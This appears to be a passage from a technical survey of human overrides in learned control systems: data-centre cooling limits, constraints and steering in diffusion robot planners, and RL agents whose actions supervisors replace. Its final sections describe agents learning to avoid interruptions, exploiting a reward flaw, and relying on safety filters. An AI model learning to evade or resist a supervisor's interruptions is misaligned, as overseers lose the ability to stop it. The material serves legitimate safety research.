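Facility managers can easily judge whether a situation is acceptable, but writing down every rule in mathematical form is much harder, and they had never had to do it. Before the tests, they drew up the list of limits with Trane and BCOOLER's developers. The managers picked some of the values in the limits themselves, and the limits interacted in complicated ways.

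In some of the five-minute rounds, BCOOLER produced no action. The developers checked the filtering steps and found that they had removed every candidate. They identified which limits conflicted and fixed them with Trane's help.

Two sensible limits can conflict. Suppose one rule requires at least 1,000 gallons of condenser water a minute for each running chiller, and another caps the total flow at 2,500 gallons a minute. With one or two chillers running, many flow rates satisfy both rules. With three, the first rule requires at least 3,000 gallons a minute, so no flow rate can satisfy both. The conflict would not appear until a hot day when the plant needed the third chiller.

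If no candidate action meets the limits, BCOOLER hands the plant back to the rule-based controller, whereas Timefold's solver by default breaks a hard constraint when it can't satisfy them all. Handing the plant back keeps the building cool, but BCOOLER saves no energy while the rule-based controller is running. The plant may also still break the limits, because the managers wrote them for BCOOLER and the rule-based controller sometimes broke them. A lack of feasible actions is at least easy to notice, because BCOOLER stops producing actions.

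### Limits that were too tight

Other limits left BCOOLER with many candidates but excluded the good ones, so its performance degraded silently. Luo and colleagues write that it was overly constrained "numerous times".

The team found these limits by regularly comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old rule-based controller. Several times, the rule-based controller had used settings in the same plant that BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed them. This was good evidence that the limits were stricter than necessary, so the team and Trane relaxed them.

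The sensor records showed that other limits were too tight. In some cases, both controllers broke the same observation constraint. If the controller that had been running the building for years could not stay within a limit, the limit was probably wrong. The team also worked with Trane to correct these limits.

Both checks compare against the old controller, so they miss any limit that rules out something the old controller never did. BCOOLER saved energy partly by making the condenser water colder than the rule-based controller did, which meant more work for the cooling towers but less for the chillers. In the data that Luo and colleagues present, the rule-based controller kept the condenser water setpoint fixed. If a manager had forbidden anything colder, comparing the two controllers would not have revealed the limit's effect, because the old one never used a colder setpoint.

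The team could look for such limits by comparing BCOOLER's choices with and without each one, much as Sarwar's framework does for a user's forced choice. This would show which limits change decisions most often, but not whether relaxing them is safe.

### Handing one decision to fixed rules

The team did not let the learned model decide how many chillers to run. Frequent switching wears chillers out, so one limit prevented them from turning on and off more than once every two hours. Before switching off one of three chillers, BCOOLER would therefore have had to predict whether the other two could cool the building for the next two hours. Most other settings need a forecast of only 5 to 15 minutes.

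To make the learning task easier, the developers wrote rules for the number of chillers instead of training the networks to predict further ahead. They based the rules on historical data and engineers' knowledge of what was safe. The rules set the number first, and the learned model then selects the other settings to suit it. The number of chillers is therefore pinned, although a program updates it as conditions change. The order in which the chillers start can change even less often, only every few weeks, and the team left it out of BCOOLER's control.

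The number of chillers running has a large effect on energy use. In the plant's records for one range of outdoor temperatures, two chillers used more energy than one when cooling demand was about 200 tons (a ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts of heat), but less at 800 tons. If the rules switch on the second chiller too early or too late, the learned model can only find the best temperatures and flows for the wrong number of chillers. Luo and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

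A simulation offers some evidence of how well a learned model could decide when to switch chillers on and off. In *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Wong, Dutta and colleagues, most of them DeepMind researchers, divided control of a simulated two-chiller plant between two learned agents. One agent switched the chillers on and off, then let the other adjust the temperatures for between five minutes and four hours. The plant used 17% less energy under the two agents than under a rule-based controller. Because the rule-based controller had a fixed temperature setpoint, some of the saving may have come from better temperatures rather than better switching.

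The same study shows why engineers might prefer fixed rules. Wong and colleagues also trained a single agent to make all the decisions, with a reward for sharing the work equally between the chillers. This agent switched the chillers on and off every five minutes, which would damage real machines, but it earned a higher reward than the pair of agents. The team tried penalties for frequent switching, but the agents then struggled to learn anything useful. In another version, one agent could switch the chillers only once an hour. It sometimes shut off all the chillers to save energy, and the building got too warm.

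A rule that forbids frequent switching can therefore prevent damage that is hard to express as a penalty. Engineers could impose this rule and still let a learned model choose how many chillers to run, provided that it predicts far enough ahead.

### Taking control away from BCOOLER

The building management system, which passes commands to the equipment, ran its own safety checks and could change BCOOLER's settings before the equipment received them. The plant therefore did not always carry out the action BCOOLER chose, and a model that learns from the requested action in such cases will learn the wrong effect for that action.

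The rule-based controller ran the plant by default. BCOOLER could send settings, but the plant did not apply them until an operator turned on a switch. The system automatically returned control to the rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, or if it produced no action because of a bug or conflicting limits. Either Trane or the developers of BCOOLER could also turn it off if they were uncomfortable with its actions. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to turn the switch back on.

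These shutdowns also helped the team find faults. Some sensors had stuck on one value or reported impossible ones, and others used different units from their limits. If a sensor reports Celsius and its limit is in Fahrenheit, for example, the planner can satisfy the limit and still let the water get far too warm. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but the team found some only by watching BCOOLER's performance closely or noticing that the system had shut it out.

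### More recent tests

Evidence from real plants is still scarce. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that algorithms for learned cooling control have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. Khabbazi and colleagues found that only 4% of 2,892 papers on advanced control of heating and cooling described field tests.

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the larger recent tests, in a commercial data centre. A controller trained on historical data set the fan speeds and water valves of the units that blow cold air into the server rooms. In 2,000 hours of experiments, it used 14% to 21% less cooling energy and broke no safety or operational limits.

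Zhan and colleagues chose the penalties that BCOOLER's developers had avoided. During training, the controller loses reward in proportion to

**ln(1 + exp(T − ρ))**

where T is the temperature at a sensor between the server racks and ρ is the safety threshold. The expression equals about 0.05 when the temperature is three degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 3.05 when it is three degrees above. The controller therefore has a small incentive to keep well below the threshold and a much larger one not to exceed it. A separate weight determines how much energy a degree is worth. The penalty alone guarantees nothing, because a low enough weight would make it worthwhile to overheat the servers. The clean record over 2,000 hours suggests that the weight was high enough for the conditions in that data centre.

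A test on a heating network had a worse result. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learned controller at a research factory with two engines that generate both heat and electricity, a boiler and a heat store. Its designers allowed only three options for each of these four machines, or 81 combinations, and required the engines to run for at least three hours at a time. In a 90-day simulation, the controller's operating costs were 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 cents for fixed rules. Over three days in the real factory, it cost slightly more than the fixed rules, at 8.6 cents against 8.3, and the water fell further below its target temperature, by 3.5°C against 1.1°C.

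The designers restricted the options to make the controller more stable, and it did run stably. Lademann and colleagues warn that such restrictions can exclude the best solution, but they attribute the poor result mainly to differences between the simulation and the real factory, not to the restrictions. They also note that the controller had no forecasts of prices or demand. Three days is a short test, and the heat stores started each run at different temperatures. As with BCOOLER, nobody tested the controller without its limits.

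The factory also had fixed fallback rules, which took over if the temperature in one of the heat stores went outside its permitted range. The learned controller resumed automatically once the temperature recovered. The published results count any time under the fallback rules as part of the learned controller's performance, so they can't show how well it would have done alone.

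## Fixed waypoints in robot trajectory planners

A robot's path is a list of positions, often hundreds of them, and the robot must be able to move from each one to the next. If a person fixes one position, the planner may have to move many others so that the robot can still follow the path. How well a learned planner does this depends on how it enforces the fixed position and on whether its training data included anything like the path the person wants.

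### Planning by removing noise

Many recent robot planners use *diffusion*, a technique best known from image generators. Engineers add random noise to recorded paths and train a neural network to predict that noise. To make a plan, the system starts with a path of random numbers and subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each of ten to several hundred steps. The result is a new path that resembles the recorded ones.

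*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, an early planner of this kind. Diffuser treats a plan as a table in which each column holds the robot's state, such as its position, and its action at one moment. It works on all the columns at once instead of going from the first to the last. In a single step, the network uses only nearby moments, so it can only make neighbouring columns fit each other. Over many steps, these local corrections spread until the whole path is coherent.

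Janner and colleagues chose this design partly because planners that search for the best score under a learned model tend to exploit the model's mistakes, which is the optimizer's curse again. Diffuser's plans stay close to the recorded data. But the network has no list of walls or speed limits, so if its paths avoid walls, it is because the recorded paths did.

### Pinning by overwriting

After every denoising step, Diffuser overwrites the pinned entries with the required values before the network continues. Image software uses the same method, known as inpainting, to fill a hole in a photograph while keeping the surrounding pixels. Diffuser always pins the start of the path, because the robot has to begin where it is. It can also pin the goal or a *waypoint*, a position the robot must pass through.

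Suppose a robot on a rail plans to be at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres, and can move at most 1.5 metres per step. A person wants the middle point at 2.8 metres. If they change only that point in the finished plan, the plan becomes 0, 1, 2.8, 3, 4, and the second step is 1.8 metres, which the robot can't do.

Overwriting the point during planning lets the other points adjust. As a crude stand-in for the network, suppose each update moves every point except the two ends to halfway between its neighbours. Starting from the edited path, the first update gives 0, 1.4, 2, 3.4, 4. The middle point has moved back to 2, so the system overwrites it with 2.8 again, giving 0, 1.4, 2.8, 3.4, 4. This path is valid because its longest step is 1.4 metres, and repeating the update and overwrite leaves it unchanged.

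Now suppose the person wants the middle point at 3.5. No valid path exists, because the robot can travel at most 3 metres in two steps. BCOOLER handed control back when its limits left it no options, but the overwriting procedure has no way to do this. The toy version returns 0, 1.75, 3.5, 3.75, 4, which keeps the pin but breaks the speed limit in each of the first two steps. OptaPlanner also lets a pin break a hard constraint, but its score shows the violation. A planner that learned the speed limit only from examples has no explicit rule for scoring the path, so somebody has to write a separate check.

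Pins like these can work very well when the training data suit them. Janner and colleagues tested Diffuser in three simulated mazes with the start and goal pinned. It scored between 114 and 123, where anything above 100 beats a reference expert. When they moved the goal at random in each run, Diffuser scored 127 to 132 without retraining, while the average score of the best competing learned method fell from 47 to 17. The training data came from a controller that travelled between random places in the maze, so nearly any pair of start and goal resembled a journey in that data.

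After training only on straight paths, Diffuser could also join pieces of them into V-shaped paths that were not in its data. None of these results measure how much a badly chosen waypoint worsens a plan, because a start and a goal are part of the task and the planner has no better alternative to them.

### Steering a trained robot

People often want to change a robot's behavior as it acts, without retraining its policy. Researchers call this *inference-time steering*. *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares several methods, measuring both whether the robot did what the person wanted and whether the motion worked.

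People could give the system three kinds of input. Two of them guided the path without fixing any positions. A person could click on a point in a camera image, and the system scored each path by its average distance from that point, or they could sketch a route, which the system compared with the path moment by moment. The third input, physically pushing the robot's arm, fixed the start of the path. The system replaced the first few positions with the ones the person had imposed and planned the rest from there.

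The first test used a maze. The team trained a diffusion policy, which generates robot movements by denoising, on 4 million steps of collision-free travel. They then drew sketches at 100 random locations and had the policy generate 32 paths for each sketch. Some of the sketches went through walls.

| Method | How it uses the sketch | Distance from sketch (closest path) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
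| Random sampling | Ignores it | 0.27 | 1% |
| Post-hoc ranking | Generates many paths and picks the closest | 0.16 | 1% |
| Output perturbation | Moves the robot to an early point of the sketch and plans from there | 0.16 | 2% |
| Biased initialisation | Starts from a noisy copy of the sketch instead of pure noise | 0.11 | 6% |
| Guided diffusion | Pulls the path towards the sketch at each denoising step | 0.11 | 6% |
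| Stochastic sampling | Applies the same pull several times at each noise level | 0.10 | 1% |

Ranking is safe because it only picks among paths the policy would have produced anyway, but it can't find a route outside the batch. Biased initialisation and guided diffusion followed the sketch more closely but hit walls six times as often. Stochastic sampling came closest to the sketch and added almost no collisions.

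Wang and colleagues explain that guided diffusion roughly adds the policy's distribution to the person's preferences, while stochastic sampling roughly multiplies the two. Suppose a robot can pass a post on the left or the right. The policy gives each side a probability of 0.5 and never drives into the post. A person clicks slightly to the right of the post, which gives preferences of 0.1 for left, 0.6 for the middle and 0.3 for right. With guided diffusion, the average is 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the robot hits the post three times in ten. With stochastic sampling, the products are 0.05, 0 and 0.15. After rescaling, the robot goes left a quarter of the time and right three quarters of the time, and never hits the post.

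If a pin is impossible, meaning the policy gives zero probability to every path through the pinned point, the multiplication gives zero everywhere and there is nothing to sample. Overwriting still produces a path, but that path isn't a sample from any distribution of valid paths.

In the second test, users in virtual reality drew sketches to tell a simulated robot which block to stack next. With ranking, every motion succeeded, but the robot chose the intended block only 33% of the time. Strong guided diffusion raised that to 86% but cut motion success to 15%. When the guidance was switched off halfway through denoising, the robot still chose the intended block 83% of the time, and 84% of its motions succeeded. By the halfway point, the path's rough shape and target block were already settled, so the unguided second half could fill in a motion like those in the training data.

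### When a correction makes the robot fail

The third test used a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. The team had trained the arm's policy on 60 demonstrations of putting a bowl in a microwave and 60 of putting it in a sink. Users watched the robot start a randomly chosen action and tried to switch it to a different one.

| Method | Robot did what the user wanted | Motion succeeded | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
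| No steering | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Guided diffusion (click) | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Stochastic sampling (click) | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Physical correction (push) | 89% | 37% | 30% |

Pushing the arm was the most reliable way to make the robot follow the user, but it was also the least useful. After a push, the robot completed the task the user wanted 30% of the time, slightly less often than with no steering. When the robot did follow the user, it succeeded about 34% of the time after a push, compared with 77% with stochastic sampling. Guided diffusion had almost no effect because the team kept the guidance weak, since stronger guidance made the movements incoherent.

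These figures come from one policy in one toy kitchen. The methods also used different inputs, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference came from pushing and how much from the planning method. Wang and colleagues left a proper user study for future work. Still, the gap between 89% and 37% is large, and the maze and block-stacking tests show the same pattern.

This happens because the policy has only learned which movements tended to follow which situations in its demonstrations. No demonstration showed a bowl going through a closed microwave door, so the policy rarely produces that movement, but nothing in the policy represents the door as a constraint. A push can leave the arm at an angle, or at a point in the task, that no demonstration covered, a problem researchers call *distribution shift*. The network still produces a movement there, but the movement is unreliable, and a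 bad one takes the arm to a position even further from the demonstrations.

One maze result shows that pinning a position can increase collisions even when the position itself is safe. The team also tested a second type of policy, which tends to predict a single path for each situation. They moved the robot to an early point on the person's sketch, after checking that this point was not inside a wall. The collision rate rose from 16% to 35% because the policy could not reliably continue from there.

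In the value formula, such an override adds model error instead of avoiding it. A person who corrects a robot may well know better than the robot where the arm should be, but they usually don't know which nearby positions appeared in the training data.

### Paths trapped at a boundary

If the learned rules are unreliable, engineers can write the important ones down and enforce them during planning. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this for Diffuser using *control barrier functions* from control theory.

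A barrier function b gives each position a number that is positive where the robot may go, zero on the boundary, and negative where it may not. For a round post with a radius of 2 metres, b could be the distance from the centre minus 2. In its simplest form, the rule for each denoising step is

**rate of change of b ≥ −ε·b**

where ε is a positive constant. If ε is 0.5, a point one metre outside the post may approach it at a rate of at most 0.5. A point on the boundary may not move inwards at all, and a point one metre inside must move outwards at a rate of at least 0.5. At each step the system makes the smallest change to the network's proposal that satisfies this rule for every point on the path. Noise will usually put some points inside the post at first, but they drift out before the plan is finished.

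Under this rule, a point that has entered the permitted area can't leave it, so it can get stuck on the wrong side of an obstacle. Suppose the noise leaves one point on the left of a post while the rest of the path forms on the right. The network pulls the stray point towards its neighbours, but the point stops at the edge of the post. In the conference version of *SafeDiffuser*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this a *local trap*, which they define as a point on a boundary whose distance from the previous point exceeds a threshold.

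Every position in a trapped path is permitted, so checking only the positions reveals no fault. The fault is in the jump between two of them, which the robot may be unable to make without going through the post. This failure is a good example of silent degradation because the system has enforced the limit exactly as written.

The remedy is to loosen the limit at first. The *relaxed* version lets points violate the limit with a penalty during the first part of the denoising, and the allowed violation shrinks to zero before the end. The *time-varying* version moves the boundary itself. If a noisy point has a b of −3, the limit can start at −3 and rise gradually to 0, which gives the point time to cross to the correct side of the post's boundary before the full limit applies. The block-stacking method did the reverse, with strong guidance early and none later. The timing differs because a hard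 constraint only has to hold at the end, while guidance has to act before the path's route is settled.

Xiao and colleagues advise using the strict version only when the forbidden areas, and any overlapping groups of them, are convex, with no hollows or inward corners where a point could get stuck. If that is hard to tell, they suggest running all three versions and picking a path with no trapped points.

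In the 2023 tests, plain Diffuser's paths went well inside both of the maze's forbidden areas, and its average score was 1.02. The three safe versions kept to the limits, apart from tiny numerical errors, and scored 0.76 to 0.81. Their averages were about a fifth to a quarter lower, but the scores had spreads of 0.7 to 0.8, so the size of the loss is very uncertain. Each denoising step also took about 0.107 seconds instead of 0.007. A 256-step plan therefore took about 27 seconds instead of 2, which is a long wait for a moving robot.

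A low roof slightly lowered the scores of two simulated walking robots, from 0.35 to 0.31 and from 0.46 to 0.43, but joint limits raised a robot arm's score from 0.65 to 0.93. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the joint limits prevented collisions that the unconstrained planner had not learned to avoid.

The evidence that the remedy frees trapped points is weaker. The 2023 version shows it in pictures of individual paths, but its results table reports only compliance with the limits, scores and computing time, not the number of trapped paths. The method also needs each limit to be written as a smooth formula. It checks only the listed positions, so a separate low-level controller has to keep the robot safe as it moves between them.

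### Newer ways to enforce limits

*Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (2025) describes the weaknesses of the main ways to impose a hard constraint on a diffusion planner. A system can throw away unsafe paths, but this wastes most of the computation if valid paths are rare. It can push paths towards safety with a penalty, but the robot may be physically unable to follow the resulting path. It can also use *projection*, which moves each forbidden point into the permitted area, but this takes a lot of computation when the area has a complicated shape.

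According to *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (2025), projection also usually moves points without accounting for what the network learned about realistic motion. The resulting paths satisfy the limits but look less like the training data, and the robot performs worse when it follows them. Setting the middle of the five-point path to 2.8 without adjusting its neighbours is the same mistake.

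Later work mostly tries to let the network and the constraint adjust to each other. *DiRecT* (2026) notes that existing methods differ mainly in when and how strongly they project. *Motion Planning with Model-Based Diffusion via Constraint Optimization and Adaptive Scheduling* (2026), for example, adapts the strength of the constraint during denoising, similar to the lenient start in SafeDiffuser.

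*D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using a conventional controller to repair the path after each denoising step, based on a model of how the robot moves. Earlier systems used such a controller only at the end, when the path could be too bad for it to find a safe version. The team reports better safety and success rates than rival methods in four simulated settings, three of them with moving obstacles, and also tested the system on a real robot arm. The team was evaluating its own system, but the approach does address the right fault, because the network can respond to each repair.

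### Newer ways to steer robots

Many newer robots run on *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Users can override one by changing the instruction, but words are vague about distances and end points, as *MolmoAct* (2025) points out, and a model may respond badly to phrasing it hasn't seen. MolmoAct users can instead draw on the camera image the path they want the robot's hand to take.

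*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) addresses distribution shift by training the policy to accept several kinds of steering command, so that its training includes following commands. The drawback is that the policy has to be trained specifically for this.

Other methods don't change the trained model. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) works with models that write out a movement as a string of codes, much as a chatbot writes words. The system inserts the user's input among the codes, and the model continues from there. The paper describes the input as guiding the policy rather than overriding it.

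Methods that choose among a policy's own proposals assume that the policy can already produce a workable action but has trouble selecting it, as *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) states explicitly. In that case, staying close to the training data is the safe choice. But if every action the policy can produce will fail, a person's override can rescue the robot only if the method allows actions outside the training data.

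Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPrompt*, make this objection to the steering methods that Wang's team tested. Their system lets a person's guidance depart from the training data, then brings the robot's movement back towards it. A small separate model, trained on 500 recordings of undirected play with the same robot, turns a drawn line, a point or a rough direction into a draft movement. The system adds noise to the draft, and the robot's ordinary policy removes the noise. The amount of noise is set by γ, a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the robot follows the draft exactly, and at 1 it ignores the draft and does what the policy would have done without it.

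The robot plans in short chunks, and γ rises with each one. With ten denoising steps, for example, γ could be 0.2 for the first chunk, 0.4 for the second, and 1 by the fifth. The person's input therefore acts almost as a pin at first, then has less influence on each chunk until it has none. This suits a correction that gets the robot out of trouble, but would suit a lasting instruction, such as keeping away from a hot pan, less well because the input would have no effect after a few seconds.

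Zou and colleagues tested the system on a real arm with three different policies. The robot moved in the direction the person had indicated in 97% to 100% of interventions. Average task progress rose from 60% to between 72% and 90% with the best policy, depending on the target, and from 46% to between 52% and 62% with the weakest. In the toy kitchen, by contrast, the method that let users redirect the robot most reliably had the lowest success rate.

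The comparison is imperfect because the robots and tasks were different, and the kitchen test measured whether the robot switched to the intended action, which is harder than moving in the indicated direction. People also had to step in between 2.4 and 4.8 times on average, and even then the robots with the two weaker policies typically got only about 60% of the way through the task. The trade-off between following the person and producing a motion that works has become much milder in these tests, but a robot that follows every correction can still fail to finish.

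The team also used the corrected runs as new training data. Some successful runs contained hesitations and long detours that the policy might have copied, so the team kept only those that resembled expert demonstrations in behaviour and length. It then mixed them equally with the original data. After two or three rounds, the average number of interventions with the best policy fell from 2.86 to 1.60 across three tasks. On a bread-insertion task, the average across the three policies fell from 2.60 to 0.47.

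## Reinforcement learning agents trained while people replace their actions

Zou and colleagues could choose which corrected runs to include in their robot's training data, but a reinforcement learning agent usually learns from everything that happens while it acts, including the results of any actions a supervisor substitutes.

As with the changes to BCOOLER's settings, it matters whether the system records the requested action or the executed one. In trial-and-error learning, this choice also affects whether the agent keeps trying an action that the supervisor repeatedly stops.

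### Two ways to record a replaced action

Suppose an agent can do a job with a fast action that earns 10 or a careful one that earns 6. Half the time, a supervisor replaces the fast action with a stop, which earns 0. The supervisor never replaces the careful action.

One kind of agent learns only from executed actions. It receives a reward of 10 whenever the fast action is carried out. When a person replaces that action with stopping, the agent attributes the reward of zero to stopping. It therefore values the fast action at 10 and keeps choosing it, although that choice earns only 5 on average.

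Another kind of agent credits each reward to the action it chose, even when the supervisor replaced it. It values the fast action at 5, the average of 10 and 0, and switches to the careful one. It would switch whenever the supervisor stepped in more than 40% of the time, because the fast action would then average less than the 6 earned by the careful one.

Which response is better depends on whether the fast action is safe. If it is safe and the supervisor was only nervous about a new machine, the first agent will earn 10 per job once supervision ends, while the second may stay at 6. If the fast action is dangerous, the first agent will still take it when nobody is there to stop it. The reward of 10 doesn't account for the danger, and the supervisor's interventions were the only sign of it in the training data.

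The second agent becomes careful only because the stops reduce its reward, so it would react the same way to a supervisor who was always wrong.

### The Modified-Action process

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a general model of this situation. They start from the *Markov decision process*, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, the reward for each action, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. This model assumes that the system executes whatever action the policy picks.

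The *Modified-Action Markov Decision Process* adds a rule for which action the system executes:

**P_A(a | π, s)**

This is the probability that the system executes action a in state s if the agent's policy is π. If nobody interferes, it equals the probability that the policy picks a. In the example, if the policy always picks the fast action, the system executes the fast action and the stop with probability 0.5 each.

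The same model covers constraints. If a policy picks three actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a constraint forbids the first, the probabilities of the other two rise to about 0.6 and 0.4. The rule for changing actions can also depend on the whole policy, so the model covers a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in other situations before letting it continue. It also covers accidental changes, such as when a damaged motor can no longer carry out some commands.

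### What four algorithms learn

Three of the algorithms that Langlois and Everitt analyse store a number Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from executing action a in state s. After each step, they update it:

**Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]**

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and α is the learning rate. In all three, a is the action the system executed. They differ in a′, the action they use to value the next state.

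*Q-learning* updates its values using the action with the highest Q in the next state, even if a supervisor then replaces that action. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values for a world with no replacements, so the policy that follows them is optimal there. *Virtual Sarsa* updates its values using a next action, a′, drawn from the agent's own policy, and it converges to the same values.

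*Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that the system executes next, after any replacement. Its value estimates therefore reflect later replacements but not one at the current step. In the example, it would still value the fast action at 10 but would value arriving at that decision at only 5. By the theorem, it converges if its equations have a solution, but Langlois and Everitt construct a small case with no solution.

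The fourth method, an *evolution strategy*, tries out whole policies and favours the ones with the highest total reward, without updating individual actions. The policy with the highest total reward is the best one given the replacements, although the search can get stuck before finding it. In the example, the method would compare total rewards of 5 and 6 and pick the careful action.

Two of the experiments used small grid worlds from earlier research. In one, a supervisor could halt the agent on its way to a goal. In the other, the agent could earn a small reward by crossing a square that held a bottle of whisky, but the system then replaced 90% of the agent's actions with random ones, mostly away from the goal.

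| Algorithm | Replacements it takes into account | Learned to avoid interruptions | Learned to avoid the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | None | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | None | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Later ones | Yes | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | All | Yes | Yes |

No algorithm produced the combination a developer would normally want, "no" in the third column and "yes" in the fourth. The agents that accepted interruptions failed to protect themselves from the whisky because they ignored both kinds of replacement. Virtual Sarsa's results in the interruption test were unstable late in training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

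A developer can get both by recording the two kinds of replacement differently. If Q-learning records the action the agent chose before the whisky took effect, the agent treats the whisky as part of the world and learns to avoid it. When a supervisor steps in, Q-learning can still record the action actually executed. This works only if the replacement depends on the policy's choice in the current state, not on what it would do in other states.

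In another test, the reward had a flaw that the agent could exploit, and a supervisor could replace the agent's action with an abort that subtracted 3 points. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw and averaged a reward close to −3. The other two learned to avoid the replacement and earned more. Langlois and Everitt consider the low-scoring agents arguably preferable because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

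The theorems for the first three algorithms assume a world small enough to store a separate number for every state and action. They also don't cover policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and are common in robotics. Langlois and Everitt tested one of these methods, REINFORCE, in a game where the system was most likely to execute the options the policy favoured least. REINFORCE earned −0.54 on average, compared with −0.46 for the three Q-based algorithms and 0.55 for the evolution strategy. Langlois and Everitt left explaining this result to future work.

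### Safe interruptibility

Sometimes the developer wants the agent to ignore the supervisor's interventions when it learns. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions cut the expected reward for fetching a box to 0.5, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although the owner still wants the boxes brought in.

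Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in the world. The system then follows the mixture

**θI(s) × interruption policy + (1 − θI(s)) × agent's own policy**

where θI(s) is the probability that pressing the stop button in state s actually interrupts the agent. I(s) sets this probability for each state, and θ caps it. Both belong to the agent's design, and neither describes how often people press the button. Roughly, an agent is *safely interruptible* if its own policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. This must hold for any pattern of interruptions, even as θ rises towards 1. Q-learning meets the definition under certain conditions. Ordinary Sarsa, which corresponds to Empirical Sarsa above, does not, but a simple modification fixes it.

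One of those conditions is a problem for safety: the agent has to keep trying every action in every state, so θ must stay below 1 during learning. One schedule that works is θ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is 0.5, θ is 0.95 at the hundredth visit, so on average at least one press in 20 has no effect, and to the person pressing the button it would look as if the override had failed.

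Langlois and Everitt's theorems for the Q-based algorithms require the same kind of exploration. If the supervisor in the example stopped every fast action, an agent that learned only from executed actions would never receive the reward of 10, and its estimate for the fast action would stay at its initial value. A reliable safety system is designed to create this situation, so the theorems are of little use for predicting what an agent learns while such a system is in place.

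### Shields and safety filters

Software can replace unsafe actions more consistently than a person can. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed an early method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Engineers write safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always or eventually happen, and an algorithm turns the rules into a program called a *shield*. The shield keeps the agent's decisions within the rules, regardless of how the agent learns. In every test, the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and in most they learned better. The main drawback is that someone must supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

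A *safety filter* works similarly for continuous movement, replacing an unsafe action with the closest safe one. It often uses control barrier functions, as SafeDiffuser does. If the barrier function limits a robot's approach to an obstacle to 1 metre per second and the policy outputs 3, the filter reduces the speed to 1. The filter acts as a standing override because people choose its rules.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to train value estimates on the executed action, because that action produced the outcome. But as the worked example shows, accurate values for executed actions aren't enough to teach an agent to stop proposing actions that a supervisor blocks. The textbook also warns that a policy trained with a filter on its actions may come to rely on the filter.

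### Taking the filter away

Engineers may want to remove a filter after training because it takes too much computation or depends on noisy sensors. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of removing it. They trained simulated robots to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, then tested them in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
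|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The robot trained with only a filter succeeded in almost every test with the filter on, but with the filter off it did worse than a robot that had never had one.

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, found an even larger effect with three simulated robots crossing an arena with four obstacles. They trained the robots with a safety filter in place, using soft actor-critic, a common algorithm that learns both a policy and a value estimate. When they removed the filter, all the robots reached their goals, but 98.3% of the episodes included a collision.

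They give two reasons. First, the filter turns many different proposals into the same safe action, so a reckless proposal seems to lead to the same good result as a careful one. Second, the filter prevents near-collisions, so the training data contain almost no examples of how to get out of one.

The first reason shows the limits of crediting outcomes to the agent's own choice. In the earlier example, doing so made the agent careful because it lost 10 points with each stop. But a safety filter changes the action as little as possible, so the robot usually still makes progress. If the supervisor had replaced the fast action with something worth 9, the agent would have valued choosing the fast action at 9.5 and never switched to the careful one.

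### Penalties for needing the filter

Yang and colleagues make the agent pay for each correction. One part of their penalty grows with the amount by which the proposed action breaks the safety rule. The other part is

**exp(−d²/σ²) − 1**

where d is the difference between the proposed and the filtered velocity and σ is a constant. This is 0 if the filter changes nothing, about −0.63 if d equals σ, and never below −1. The full penalty carries a large weight in the reward, so the policy learns to propose actions that the filter would leave alone.

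The penalty accounts for almost all of the improvement in the table. Adding the filter during training raised the success rate in tests without a filter from 91.9% to 92.7%, which is within the sampling error of 1,000 tests. The gap was larger when the team added random disturbances to the robot's movement, with 91.7% success after training with both the filter and the penalty and 87.6% after training with the penalty alone. The filter also prevented safety violations during training, which a penalty alone cannot do.

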